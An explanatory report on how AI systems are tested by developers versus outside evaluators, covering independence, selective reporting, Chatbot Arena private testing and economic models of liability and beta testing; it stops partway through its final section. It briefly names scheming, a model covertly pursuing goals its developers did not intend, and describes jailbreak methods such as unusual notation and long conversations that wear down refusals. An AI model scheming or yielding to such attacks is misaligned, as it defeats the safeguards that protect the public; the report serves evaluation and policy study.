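# Independent evaluation of AI systems compared with developer-run testing

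## Who tests AI systems, and who controls the tests

Companies that build advanced AI systems test them before and after release to learn what the systems can do and how they fail. Outside organisations test some of the same systems. A few of these organisations are government institutes, and many of the others are small nonprofits. Nearly all need the company's cooperation to test anything the public cannot already use.

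A developer knows how it built its system and can run any test it likes. It also wants to sell the product, so outsiders have reason to discount the favorable results it reports. Outside testers have less incentive to skew the results, but they usually have far less information about the system. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose closing this gap by giving outside auditors deep access to companies' private information, an arrangement that is rare in 2026.

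### What an evaluation is

Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or of the organisation that runs it. They use "verification" only for checking whether a particular claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used for training. They use "audit" for a systematic examination by a qualified party that gives others assurance about a company's statements or its compliance with a standard.

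A capability test measures what a system can do. The AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, often uses "capture the flag" tasks for this, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. Testers hide a piece of data (the flag) on a target computer, give the AI model software tools, and score it on whether it finds the flag. Scores can differ greatly from one area of cyber security to another, so a poor result in one area is weak evidence about the rest.

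A safeguard test measures whether a system's protections hold. If a developer has trained its model to refuse questions about making a nerve agent, testers try to get the answer anyway, perhaps by writing the compound in an unusual notation or by gradually weakening the refusal over a long conversation. Both techniques appear in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers. The protections must be on for a safeguard test, but they interfere with capability tests, so developers frequently give the US government's testing centre, CAISI, versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed.

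A review of company practice looks at people and procedures. The reviewer may read governance records, interview staff, and compare the company's actions with its published safety policy. The organisation SaferAI, for example, rates how mature each company's risk management is. According to Brundage and colleagues, such reviews were comparatively rare at the end of 2025, and most outside assessors concentrated on the models themselves.

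### Who does the testing

In developer-run testing, the company's own staff choose the tests, run them and decide what to publish. Members of the Frontier Model Forum typically work in two stages. First, an internal team checks whether a new model crosses a capability threshold, such as the ability to substantially help someone build a biological weapon. If it does, the company adds safeguards, tests whether they work, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. On release, the company often publishes a "system card", a report that includes test results. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that the company may give few details of how it reached those results.

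A commissioned evaluator is an outside body that the developer selects and usually pays. Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture in September 2026, around the time it and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Some commissioned work only supplies expertise the company lacks. For example, biosecurity specialists may design a test that AI engineers could not, and the company then uses it internally.

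An independent evaluator is an outside body whose pay, methods and conclusions the developer does not control. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how much work AI systems can do on their own, nearly meets this definition. NPR reports that it takes no payment from AI companies or their employees and chooses its own research methods. But METR discloses that it works with unreleased models and uses AI companies' products without paying for all the computing, and that these benefits give it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies.

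Apollo Research and Transluce are often mentioned alongside METR. Apollo Research looks for "scheming", in which a model covertly works towards goals its developers did not intend. Transluce is a research nonprofit whose head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group for organisations that evaluate AI systems. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) named all three among the small groups from which Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking support. Whether an evaluator's work is commissioned or independent can vary by job. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, asks for money to cover its costs on some jobs and accepts none on others.

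Governments also run their own tests. The UK's AI Security Institute has been building its evaluation team since November 2023 and tests models both before and after release. Its American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. All five major US developers had by then made voluntary agreements to give it early access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Both countries belong to the ten-member International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which develops shared methods and describes them in its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026).

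A government-funded tester can be independent of developers but still depends on the government. CAISI has since become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November 2026 AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that the centre had about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had begun reporting informally to the White House. Some critics fear that findings could be altered or muted to suit the industry, while other observers think that closeness to the president might bring the centre prominence and funds. AP's article gives no example of an altered finding.

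### Four decisions that determine independence

The label "independent" settles little until one knows who decides what. Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*, break the matter into four decisions. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.) The four belong to a longer checklist for outside scrutiny called ASPIRE, which stands for access, searching attitude, proportionality to the risks, independence, resources and expertise. Following earlier work by Raji and colleagues, they argue that a developer has to give up some control over each of these decisions before the scrutiny counts as independent:

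- who selects the evaluator, and who pays it
- who sets the scope and the methods
- who grants access to the system
- who controls what happens to the results

A company that picks and pays its evaluator can reward friendly treatment, if only by hiring the same firm again. When Anthropic brought in Accenture as an evaluator, Accenture already had a business relationship with another part of Anthropic, promoting its AI tools to other firms. NPR found that the two companies' press releases did not address the potential conflict. Outsiders have no simple way to rule out that Accenture will go easy on Anthropic, though none of this proves that it will.

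A company that controls the scope of an evaluation can exclude awkward questions. A company that controls access can prevent the evaluation altogether, so Anderljung and colleagues call this control a de facto veto. The length of access matters as much as permission. OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days with its Astra model before release, according to a SecureBio disclosure described by NPR. SecureBio cut the scope of its work and ultimately got four days. Under the AI Evaluator Forum's voluntary standard, AEF-1, an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

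A developer that can stop an evaluator from sharing its findings can make those findings useless. SecureBio tries to prevent this with its own rules. It shows developers its reports before publication and lets them mark confidential business information for removal, but it does not let them hide unfavourable findings. When it removes something, it states whether the removal materially affects its conclusions.

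Under its own rules, SecureBio controls the methods, the analysis and the write-up. But in the Astra case, OpenAI controlled the model and the release date, and so determined how much SecureBio would have to write up.

### Producing a result and judging a conclusion

Outside assessors do two different jobs that people often conflate. One is to produce new facts, such as by testing a model. The other is to judge whether a developer's facts support its conclusion. Buck, of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drew this distinction on the forum LessWrong and calls the two jobs "fact generation" and "evidence analysis". METR has done both. It generates facts when it measures a model's dangerous capabilities, and it analysed Anthropic's evidence when it reviewed the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

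The skills plausibly differ, and so does the reliance on the developer. Buck suspects that when AI poses the greatest risk, outsiders will produce only a small part of the relevant facts and companies will report the rest. A reviewer would then rely mostly on material from the company. If the review rests on private facts that it does not state, readers must trust the reviewer's judgement as well as the company's data. A reviewer can avoid this by using only evidence that readers may see, but must then leave out whatever the company will not disclose.

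The Frontier Model Forum draws a different line, between confirmatory and robustness assessments. A confirmatory assessment checks the developer's own work, and it can take several forms:

- In a replication, outsiders re-run the developer's tests. They usually pick results that were surprising or close to a threshold, and they may need a nearly identical version of the model along with the exact prompts and scoring rules.
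- In a methodology review they run nothing and consider whether the tests measure the right thing. A quiz on pathogens, for example, may reflect general microbiology rather than the ability to make a weapon.
- In a holistic review they follow the whole argument from test results to the claim that a model is safe, looking for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

In a robustness assessment, outside evaluators use their own methods to check whether the developer's conclusion holds. The Forum cites METR's task suites and Apollo Research's techniques for detecting scheming as examples. These assessments also include adversarial testing, in which specialists attack a model's safeguards as a malicious user would.

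The Forum draws the line differently from Buck. A replication generates new facts but reuses the developer's questions, so it can expose a scoring error and still miss a danger that nobody at the company thought to test for. A methodology review may catch the missing question, but not a bug in the code that ran the test. Robustness work is the most likely to find something the company did not expect. It also needs testers who are skilled at drawing out a model's full abilities and know the subject deeply, and the Forum considers such people scarce.

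### What the developer knows and others do not

Economists call it information asymmetry when one side knows relevant facts that the other cannot observe. They divide it into hidden action and hidden knowledge, and both occur in AI testing.

Hidden action concerns how much care someone took. For example, two companies might each announce that specialists tried and failed to break their new model's safeguards. One may have given twenty specialists two months, while the other gave two specialists an afternoon. The announcements can read exactly alike, so a customer can't tell which company took more care.

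A developer has hidden knowledge when it knows more than outsiders do about how risky its product is. Tobacco companies had data showing that their products were harmful and concealed it for about fifty years. Anderljung and colleagues expect AI developers to face similar incentives when they inform others about risk. For example, an AI company might know from internal tests that its model gives useful help with a cyberattack, but publish only the tests in which the model did badly.

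Test results on their own are poor evidence of how careful a company was. A careful company may build a dangerous system because the system is very capable, and a careless one may build something too weak to hurt anybody. Testing the model mainly helps outsiders learn what the company knows about it and they don't. To learn how much care the company took, they would do better to look at its records and talk to its staff.

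A company can also avoid running tests that might reveal problems. Anderljung and colleagues warn that developers may have an incentive to keep "blinders on" and stay unaware of serious problems. Such a company has no damaging test result to hide, but it hides its decision not to test.

These gaps affect careful companies as well as the public. If buyers cannot tell safe systems from unsafe ones, one developer can spend heavily on safety while a rival spends less and makes the same claims. Economists call this adverse selection, and Brundage and colleagues cite it as one reason for outside audits.

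### Observing results without setting policy

In this report, an evaluator observes and reports. It can find that a model helps a novice attack a computer network and, depending on its contract, tell the developer, the government or the public. It cannot set the level of risk at which a model becomes unacceptable, order a repair or postpone a release. A favourable result is also not a licence to release the model. The AI Security Institute considered the science too immature for independent evaluations to certify that a system is safe.

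A regulator can block a product from sale. In many countries, a company may not sell a new drug until an agency has approved it. Governments tended to acquire this power only after disasters. According to Brundage and colleagues, the United States made approval before sale mandatory after a 1937 medicine, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. Some bodies both test products and regulate them. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets the national safety standards.

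The US government kept the testing of AI models separate from the decision to restrict them in 2026, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI, part of the same department, had apparently tested one of the models only days before it went offline, but its evaluations seem to have had little influence on the decision. Nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to CAISI.

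The British institute has no direct regulatory powers either, but developers seem to use its work. Transformer observed that the reports from OpenAI on GPT-5.6 and from Anthropic on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the institute found and none from CAISI. Audit laws don't necessarily give evaluators a veto. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor but would let them ignore the auditor's recommendations.

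## How control of the test shapes what a developer looks for and reports

A developer that runs its own tests can give outsiders a false picture even if every number it publishes is accurate. It chooses what to test, when to stop and what to publish, and each of these choices can hide a danger.

A company that wants to show that its model refuses to help with cyberattacks could test it with single questions and leave out long conversations, in which refusals can weaken. If the model refuses 99% of the single questions, the company can truthfully publish that figure, and many readers will not think to ask about long conversations.

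A developer can mislead readers just as badly by choosing when to stop testing. Suppose a model gives dangerous help in one attempt out of ten, and staff test it in batches of ten attempts. Each batch has a 35% chance of containing no dangerous answers. If staff keep testing until they get a clean batch, they have an 88% chance of finding one within five batches. The company can then truthfully report that ten attempts produced no dangerous answers, though readers would judge that result differently if they knew about the earlier batches.

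A developer can skew its test results without bad intent. An engineer who sees an alarming result will probably check the test for bugs, but one who sees a reassuring result may not. Over time, the team corrects more errors that make the model look dangerous than errors that make it look safe.

### Why silence should give bad news away

Economists have argued that hiding bad results shouldn't work, because customers can treat silence as bad news, which pushes nearly every seller to publish its results (Grossman, 1981, *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*; Milgrom, 1981, *Good News and Bad News*).

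In a hypothetical market, ten AI companies sell systems with safety grades from 1 to 10, one company for each grade. Each company knows its grade and can prove it, and customers pay more for safer systems. If every company stayed silent, customers would assume the average grade, 5.5, so the companies with grades 6 to 10 would gain by publishing. Customers would then realise that the silent companies had grades of 5 or below, averaging 3, and the companies with grades 4 and 5 would publish too. This continues until only the company with grade 1 is silent, and everyone can then work out its grade.

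Economists call this process "unraveling". It requires that companies can prove their results cheaply and that customers know the results exist. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unraveling stops partway when customers don't know this.

To see why, suppose there are ten more companies with the same spread of grades that never tested their systems. Customers can't tell an untested company from one that is hiding a bad grade. The tested companies with grades 5 to 10 still publish. Those with grades 1 to 4 stay silent, as do the ten untested companies, and the average grade of all the silent companies is about 4.6. A company that knows its grade is 1 would therefore only lose by publishing, because customers treat any silent company as about a 4.6.

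Outsiders rarely know which tests an AI developer has run. If a system card has no results for long conversations, the company may have found something bad and left it out, or it may never have run the test. A company that never ran the test can hardly prove that it didn't. Companies could partly fix this problem by registering tests before they run them, as drug companies do with many trials, because outsiders would then notice a missing result.

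### Why a duty to publish can reduce testing

A government could make developers publish everything they find, but Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, found that companies have less reason to learn about risks if they must publish whatever they learn.

In a simple example, a system is equally likely to be safe, and worth $100 to a customer, or unsafe, and worth $20. Customers would therefore pay $60 for a system they knew was untested. Testing costs a company $5 per customer, and a third of companies cannot test.

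When publication is voluntary, companies that test will publish good results and hide bad ones. Half of the companies that publish nothing are then untested, and half are hiding a bad result. Customers can't tell which are which, so they pay $40, the average of $60 for an untested product and $20 for one with a bad result. A company that tests gets $100 if the result is good and $40 if it hides a bad one. That averages $70, or $65 after the cost of the test, which is more than the $40 it would get without testing.

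If companies must publish their test results, customers know that a company that publishes nothing has not tested, so they pay it $60. A company that tests gets either $100 or $20, which also averages $60, but it has spent $5 on the test, so it makes more money by not testing.

In this case, the duty to publish stops the company from hiding results, but it also stops the company from testing. Polinsky and Shavell conclude that compulsory publication is better if one takes companies' knowledge as given, but that voluntary publication may still be better overall because it leads companies to learn more. The difference disappears under strict liability, because a company then pays for any harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless and whatever customers knew about the risk.

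This supports Anderljung and colleagues' worry that developers may prefer to keep "blinders on". But the effect is weaker when a company can repair what it finds. If a $10 repair made the unsafe system safe, a company that tested would always end up with a $100 product. After paying for the test and, half the time, the repair, it would keep $90 on average, compared with $60 for an untested system. A law can also require both testing and publication, though someone must then decide which tests are good enough.

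### How much the best of many results exaggerates

When a company tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best score, this selection has a measurable effect. Any test score depends partly on luck, such as which questions came up and who judged the answers. The standard error is the usual measure of how far a score tends to be from the true value.

Suppose a company builds 27 variants of a model, all exactly equally good, and tests each one once. Some will score above their true level and some below. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of the 27 scores will on average lie about 2 standard errors above the true value. A single test would give a score that high only about 2% of the time. The exaggeration grows quickly at first and then slows down:

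| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The company can easily remove this exaggeration, on average, by testing the winning variant again on fresh questions and publishing only the new score. Errors in the new score are as likely to lower it as to raise it.

Variants differ in quality, so the best score partly reflects a better model. If the true differences between variants are about as large as the measurement errors, the top score will average about 2.8 standard errors above the average variant's true quality, with half of that lead due to better quality and half to luck.

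Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, built this kind of reporting into a simulation of the AI market. Six simulated developers competed over 40 rounds, and each model's published score on a benchmark was the highest it had ever received, so later results could never lower a lucky score. When they hid the benchmark questions and the weight each skill carried from the developers, the gap between scores and customer satisfaction shrank on most benchmarks but widened on a few. They offer the simulation as a source of hypotheses, and it is not evidence of what happens in the real market.

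### Private testing at Chatbot Arena

The number 27 comes from a real case involving Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. LMArena, which ran the site, turned the votes into a public ranking that developers often cited in their announcements.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected contests from the site and asked the anonymous models who their developers were. They found that LMArena let some developers test several unreleased variants in private and did not publish the scores of variants the developers dropped. Meta tested 27 variants in the period before it released its Llama 4 models.

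To see how much luck mattered, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model under different names. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. A developer that published only the higher score would have gained four places without improving the model.

They also found unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the site, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30%. A developer with more of this data can train its models to give the kind of answers that voters like.

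LMArena disputed much of this, saying that its policy on private testing was public and that any developer could take part. It said it published a score only for the model a developer released, so a developer couldn't simply report its highest test score. It also objected that the study's simulations treated a developer's variants as equally good, when the top-scoring variant may be a better model. It rejected Singh and colleagues' proposal to publish the scores of withdrawn variants, saying that the public cannot check unreleased models.

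The reply is partly persuasive. Votes cast after a release gradually correct a lucky score, and nobody has shown that Meta's score was 2 standard errors too high, since its 27 variants were surely not identical. Several members of the research team also worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same leaderboard. But Llama 4 is an awkward example for LMArena, because the version that ranked near the top was an experimental one tuned for conversation. Meta offered a different version for download, which ranked far lower when LMArena added it. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy as LMArena expected, and it tightened the policy.

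### A model of when a developer tests

Whether a developer tests a system at all depends partly on who suffers if the system turns out to be harmful. In the economics preprint *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) work out when a developer will test for harm to other people and how a government could improve on the developer's choice.

In beta testing, a developer releases a system to a limited group to learn about its effects before a wider release. One example is Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, under the name Project Glasswing.

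Their model has two periods and one developer. In the first period, the developer decides how many people may use the system. The more people use it, the better the chance of learning how harmful it is. In the second period, the developer uses whatever it has learned to decide whether to release the system to everyone or withdraw it, which stops the harm.

Each additional user adds to a harm that falls on everybody, as when a system makes fraud easier, but the developer bears only its own share. In a hypothetical town of 99 households plus the developer, the system is worth $100 to each user, and the developer charges the full $100. Each additional user causes an expected harm of $5 to every household and $5 to the developer. The developer therefore expects to gain $95 per user, so it releases the system to everyone immediately. The expected harm to all 100 parties is $500 per user, which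 leaves society with an expected net loss of $400 on each.

In symbols, let *u* be the value of the system to a user, *N* the number of households, and σ² the harm that each user is expected to cause to each household. Let χ be the developer's own exposure to that harm, where 0 means that it feels nothing and 1 means that it suffers as much as a household. If one ignores harm to the users themselves, then:

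- the developer releases the system to everyone immediately if χσ² ≤ *u*
- society would want immediate release only if (*N* + χ)σ² ≤ *u*

In the town, the developer skips the beta test whenever the expected harm per household is $100 or less, while society would want a test whenever that harm is above $1. If χ is 0, harm to others never gives the developer a reason to test.

Above the developer's threshold, both the developer and society would choose to test, but the developer would expose more people than society would want. It counts only part of the harm done during the test, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than society about the result. Under one setting of their formula, a developer that sees twice as favourable a ratio of benefit to cost as society does will test on four times as many people, up to the number that guarantees an answer.

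Better information does not remove the conflict. If a beta test in the town confirmed that the harm was $5, the developer would still release the system and society would still want to withdraw it.

### Why approval alone is not enough

In the first version of their paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that a regulator could not solve this problem by refusing to approve harmful systems. Refusal can keep a bad system off the market, but the developer still chooses how novel a system to build. Uncertainty about harm grows with novelty, and the developer counts only a small part of the harm that its project might do.

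In a 2024 revision, Guerreiro and colleagues explain why a developer would not believe a regulator's threat to refuse any system riskier than society would have chosen. Once the company has paid for development and the system is finished, the regulator will approve it if it seems likely to do more good than harm, because refusing it would only make society worse off. Rebelo says in Kellogg Insight's *The Dos and Don’ts of Regulating AI* (2024) that developers would still have an incentive to "swing for the fences".

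But society sometimes prefers a more novel system than a developer would choose. In an example from Guerreiro and colleagues, any system has a 10% chance of being harmless, and the possible harm rises steeply with novelty. A developer left alone picks a novelty level of 0.6 and releases the system without a beta test. Society would choose only 0.16 if it had to release the system without testing, but 10.7 if it could test first, because it could then try a very novel system and withdraw it if it proved harmful.

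### Liability and taxes

Another approach is to make the developer pay for the harm it causes. If it pays for all the harm to others and agrees with society about the risks, its interests match society's and it makes the right choices about testing and release, but both conditions are doubtful.

A company can't pay more than it has. A system might earn $100 per user and have a 2% chance of causing $10,000 of harm per user. The expected harm is $200 per user, which leaves society with an expected net loss of $100. But if the law caps the developer's liability at its revenue, the developer expects to pay only $2 per user (2% of $100) and make $98. Guerreiro and colleagues point out that a developer protected in this way may also skip the beta test, because it will not bear the worst outcomes that the test might have revealed.

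Disagreement about risk causes the same problem even without a cap. A developer that puts the chance of harm at 0.1% rather than 2% expects to pay only $10 per user. It goes ahead in good faith, and the threat of a larger bill doesn't deter it because it doesn't expect to have to pay one.

A regulator could instead use its own estimate of the harm to tax the developer in advance. This works fairly well for the final decision to release but badly for the size of the beta test, because an optimistic developer expects the test to go well and so wants to run a bigger one. To correct for this, the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer was. If asked, the developer would pretend to be pessimistic to owe less tax.

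Instead of asking developers for information, the regulator could charge them all the same tax per user. The tax would be right on average, but the most optimistic developers would test on too many people and the most cautious on too few. A cap on liability also causes problems for taxes paid in advance. Guerreiro and colleagues showed in the 2025 version of the paper that when the cap reduces what a developer owes, the developer generally tests on too large a group.

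### The two-stage rule

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator control the number of users directly. When a developer presents a system, the regulator allows full release if the expected harm is low enough. Otherwise, it limits the system to a beta test with a cap on the number of users. The regulator then uses the results to decide whether the developer may release the system widely or must withdraw it.

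The regulator does not need to know what the developer believes. Every developer in the model is at least as optimistic as society, so each one wants to test on at least as many people as the regulator allows. They therefore all test on the maximum number, which the regulator has set at the best level for society. The rule also works when the developer has limited liability.

The rule avoids the cost of testing every system because low-risk ones go straight to release. Rebelo told Kellogg Insight that testing trivial changes would be like running a new clinical trial because an aspirin pill had changed colour.

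In the 2026 model, the two-stage rule gives the best possible outcome for society. Approval was not enough in the 2023 version because the developer also chose how risky a system to build. The 2026 model leaves out that choice and begins with a system the developer has already designed. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues recommended combining compulsory beta tests with liability, which came close to the best outcome when testing was cheap, even with limited liability. A government that worries about what companies choose to build would still have some reason to want liability as well as the two-stage rule.

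The model also assumes that everyone sees the results of the beta test, which is a lot to assume when the developer runs the test. A regulator that sees only the results the developer chooses to show could follow the rule exactly and still approve a harmful system.

### What competition adds

The model with a single developer leaves out competition. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two companies that each choose whether to release a system now or test it privately and release it later. A company that releases first wins a larger share of the market.

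If private testing could show perfectly whether a system was safe, an early release would teach nobody anything new, and the two companies would together do best by waiting. Both may still release early, because each stands to lose customers if the other goes first. This is more likely when the first-mover advantage is stronger. It is also more likely when the systems are more similar, because if one company's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, and the two will compete for customers.

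Competition can also lead a company to delay release. When private tests are poor and the two systems are alike, a company may wait for its rival's customers to find the problems. Choi and colleagues find that, as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the outcome can shift first from a race to too little early release, and then to both companies waiting. Competition therefore does not necessarily reduce testing, but it gives a company a reason to cut a test short that is unrelated to what the test would reveal.

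### What developers do better

It makes sense to leave much of the testing to developers, because they know what data they used, what they changed since the last version and where earlier versions failed. A team that has just added training data on chemistry, for instance, knows to check whether the model has become more useful to someone making a poison. An outsider might spend the first day of a short evaluation finding out that anything had changed.

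Developers can also test a model partway through training, when changing course is still relatively easy. Outsiders often see a system only shortly before release, as SecureBio did with Astra. A developer can find a flaw, retrain the model and rerun the test within days, while an outside evaluator would need fresh access for each round.

The developer can also fix the flaws it finds. A test makes a system safer only if someone acts on the result, and in developer-run testing the people who find a flaw may work alongside the people who can fix it. A company that expects to fix problems also has much less reason to avoid discovering them, as the earlier example of the $10 repair shows.

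Guerreiro and colleagues say that liability works well when developers know far more than regulators, the two largely agree about the risks, and courts can make developers pay for the harm they cause. A government in that position could leave most of the testing to the companies and charge them for the damage. Their model supports having a regulator mainly because the two may disagree about risk, but a regulator that was badly wrong about the risks could set the wrong limits.

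Reputation gives developers another reason to be honest. A company that sells to the same businesses year after year has a lot to lose if one of them discovers that it hid a dangerous result. In the model, reputation raises χ, the developer's own exposure to the harm, which makes the developer more willing to test.

This protects against some kinds of harm better than others. If a coding assistant deletes a customer's files, the customer knows which product did it and can switch to another. If a criminal uses a chatbot to write convincing fraudulent emails, the victims will probably never learn which company's model wrote them, in which case the developer loses neither money nor reputation.

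## How an evaluator without authority can change a developer's behaviour

An outside evaluator with no power over a model's release can still damage a developer's reputation by publishing test results that name the developer, such as a finding that its model writes fraudulent emails on request. The evaluator can do this even when victims cannot trace the harm to the developer. Because the developer can foresee the damage to its reputation while building the model, it may take more care from the start.

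Whether an evaluator without authority changes a developer's behaviour depends on how likely the evaluator is to find a flaw and how likely the finding is to reach the public. The calculation below uses invented numbers to illustrate how these two probabilities combine.

### When care pays

A hypothetical developer can spend $2 million on extra care before release, which lowers the chance that its system contains a serious flaw from 40% to 10%. If someone finds the flaw and publishes it, the developer loses $10 million. Some of that loss might come from business customers. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) presents a model in which these customers pay more for access to safer systems because unsafe ones cost them money.

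In symbols:

- *c* is the cost of care ($2 million)
- *p*₀ is the chance of a serious flaw without care (0.4), and *p*₁ is the chance with care (0.1)
- *q* is the detection rate, the probability that a test finds a flaw that is there
- *r* is the reporting rate, the probability that the public hears about a flaw once the test has found it
- *L* is what the developer loses when the public hears ($10 million)

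A careless developer expects to lose *q* × *r* × *p*₀ × *L*. A careful one expects to lose *q* × *r* × *p*₁ × *L*, but has also paid *c*. Care therefore pays when

*q* × *r* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≥ *c*

With these numbers, (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* is $3 million, so *q* × *r* must be at least two-thirds, or about 0.67.

| Who tests | *q* | *r* | Chance that a flaw becomes public | Expected cost without care | Expected cost with care | Does care pay? |
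|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong independent evaluator | 0.9 | 1 | 0.90 | $3.60m | $2.90m | Yes |
| Weak independent evaluator | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | $2.00m | $2.50m | No |
| Developer that publishes 30% of the flaws it finds | 0.95 | 0.3 | 0.29 | $1.14m | $2.29m | No |
| Developer that publishes 80% of the flaws it finds | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.76 | $3.04m | $2.76m | Yes |
| Weak independent evaluator and developer that publishes 30% | – | – | 0.64 | $2.57m | $2.64m | No |

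An evaluator's independence is not enough to make a developer careful. The weak evaluator publishes everything it finds but misses half the flaws, so the developer does better to risk exposure than to be careful. A developer that tests its own system well and publishes 80% of what it finds has more reason to be careful than one that faces only a weak outside evaluator.

The last row assumes that the two tests succeed or fail independently. A flaw then stays hidden only if the outsider misses it (50%) and the developer either misses it or keeps quiet (71.5%). This happens to about 36% of flaws, so the public learns of about 64%, slightly too few to make care worthwhile for the developer. It would be worthwhile if the outsider found 54% of flaws instead of 50%.

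An effective evaluator may report few flaws because developers take more care when they expect flaws to be found. For example, if developers facing a strong evaluator were careful and produced 10 flawed systems out of 100, the evaluator would find and publish 9. If developers facing a weak evaluator were careless and produced 40, that evaluator would publish 20. A government that funded evaluators according to how many flaws they reported would favour the weak one.

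### Why the reporting rate is hard to raise

In this calculation, a developer that finds a flaw in its own system loses $10 million by publishing it and nothing by hiding it. A developer that cared only about these costs would never publish. To reach a reporting rate of 80%, it needs another reason, such as a legal duty, staff who might leak the result, or a reputation for candour that it wants to keep. That reason must already exist when the developer decides how much care to take, months before the final tests, because only the reporting rate it expects at that time can influence the decision.

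*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), a preprint on auditing AI agents, also multiplies a detection rate by a reporting rate. It sets the reporting rate at 0.6, 0.9 or 1, rising with the auditor's independence, and gives no credit when the reviewer and the reviewed are the same. These values are assumed rather than measured, but they show how demanding the condition is. In the $10 million example, an auditor with a reporting rate of 0.6 could not make care worth its cost to the developer, even if it found every flaw.

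Raising the penalty to make up for a low reporting rate also gives the developer more reason to keep its findings quiet. For the developer that publishes 30% of the flaws it finds, the loss would have to rise from $10 million to a little over $23 million for care to be worth its cost. Kofman and Lawarree (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, studied the same problem with a company's managers and auditors. When shareholders raise the punishment for a manager, the manager will pay an auditor a larger bribe to avoid it, and preventing the bribe becomes more expensive. Khalil and Lawarree (2006) found that when nobody can commit in advance to auditing, an auditor whose independence is easy to compromise may be completely useless, however heavy the penalties.

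Kofman and Lawarree compare internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude, with external auditors, who cost money but do not collude. They find that the best contract may use external audits at random. Random testing could also save money in the AI example. If the strong evaluator tested only three out of four systems, each flaw would have a 67.5% chance of becoming public, and taking care would still be just worthwhile for the developer. This works only if the developer decides how much care to take before learning which systems the evaluator will skip.

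### What the calculation leaves out

The formula leaves out the reassurance customers get when a good evaluator tests a system and publishes no flaw. Suppose 40 systems in 100 are flawed and the strong evaluator tests all 100. It publishes 36 flaws, and only 4 of the remaining 64 systems, about 6%, are flawed. With a developer that reports 30% of what it finds, about 32% of the systems with no published flaw are flawed.

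Customers who know this should pay more for a clean record from the strong evaluator. A developer that fails the evaluator's test then loses that higher price as well, so *L* grows with the quality of the test. The formula therefore probably understates how much a good evaluator can discipline a developer, as long as customers know that the test took place.

It overstates discipline when evaluators raise false alarms. Let *f* be the chance that a test reports a serious flaw in a sound system. A careful developer builds more sound systems, and each of them runs this risk, so care saves it less. The condition becomes

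(*q* − *f*) × *r* × (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L* ≥ *c*

When the false-alarm rate *f* is 0.1, the strong evaluator still makes it worthwhile for developers to take care. When *f* is 0.3 it does not, because the difference between its detection rate and its false-alarm rate has fallen to 0.6. An evaluator that condemned every system would catch every flaw but give developers no reason to avoid them. *Who Audits Whom* therefore recommends reporting a "false-flag rate" alongside the detection rate wherever someone has measured an auditor's performance.

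Evaluators often tell the developer about a flaw before release, when there may still be time to fix it. Brundage and colleagues cite cases where tests by the British and American government institutes found safety problems that developers then dealt with before release. They also suggest that companies may invest in protections earlier if they expect an independent review.

In the example, the chance to repair flaws can discourage that early investment. Suppose the developer can fix any flaw for $4 million once somebody has found it. A finding would then cost it at most $4 million, so extra care would save it only about $1.1 million against the strong evaluator, and it no longer takes care. The public may still be better off. The evaluator finds 36 of 40 flawed systems and the developer repairs them, so 4 flawed systems go on sale. Without the option to repair, the developer would have taken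 care and released 10 flawed systems.

A developer that tests its own system can do better still, because it finds 38 of the 40. Whether it repairs them depends on the reporting rate. If it expects the public to hear about 80% of the flaws it knows of, releasing one costs it $8 million on average and it will pay for the repair. At 30%, releasing the flaw costs it $3 million, which is less than the repair, so it releases all 40 flawed systems. (The example ignores any harm that the flaw does to the developer directly.)

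### Taking care and looking careful

The formula also gives the developer only one way to spend its money. A real developer can spend it on making the system safer or on making it do well in the test.

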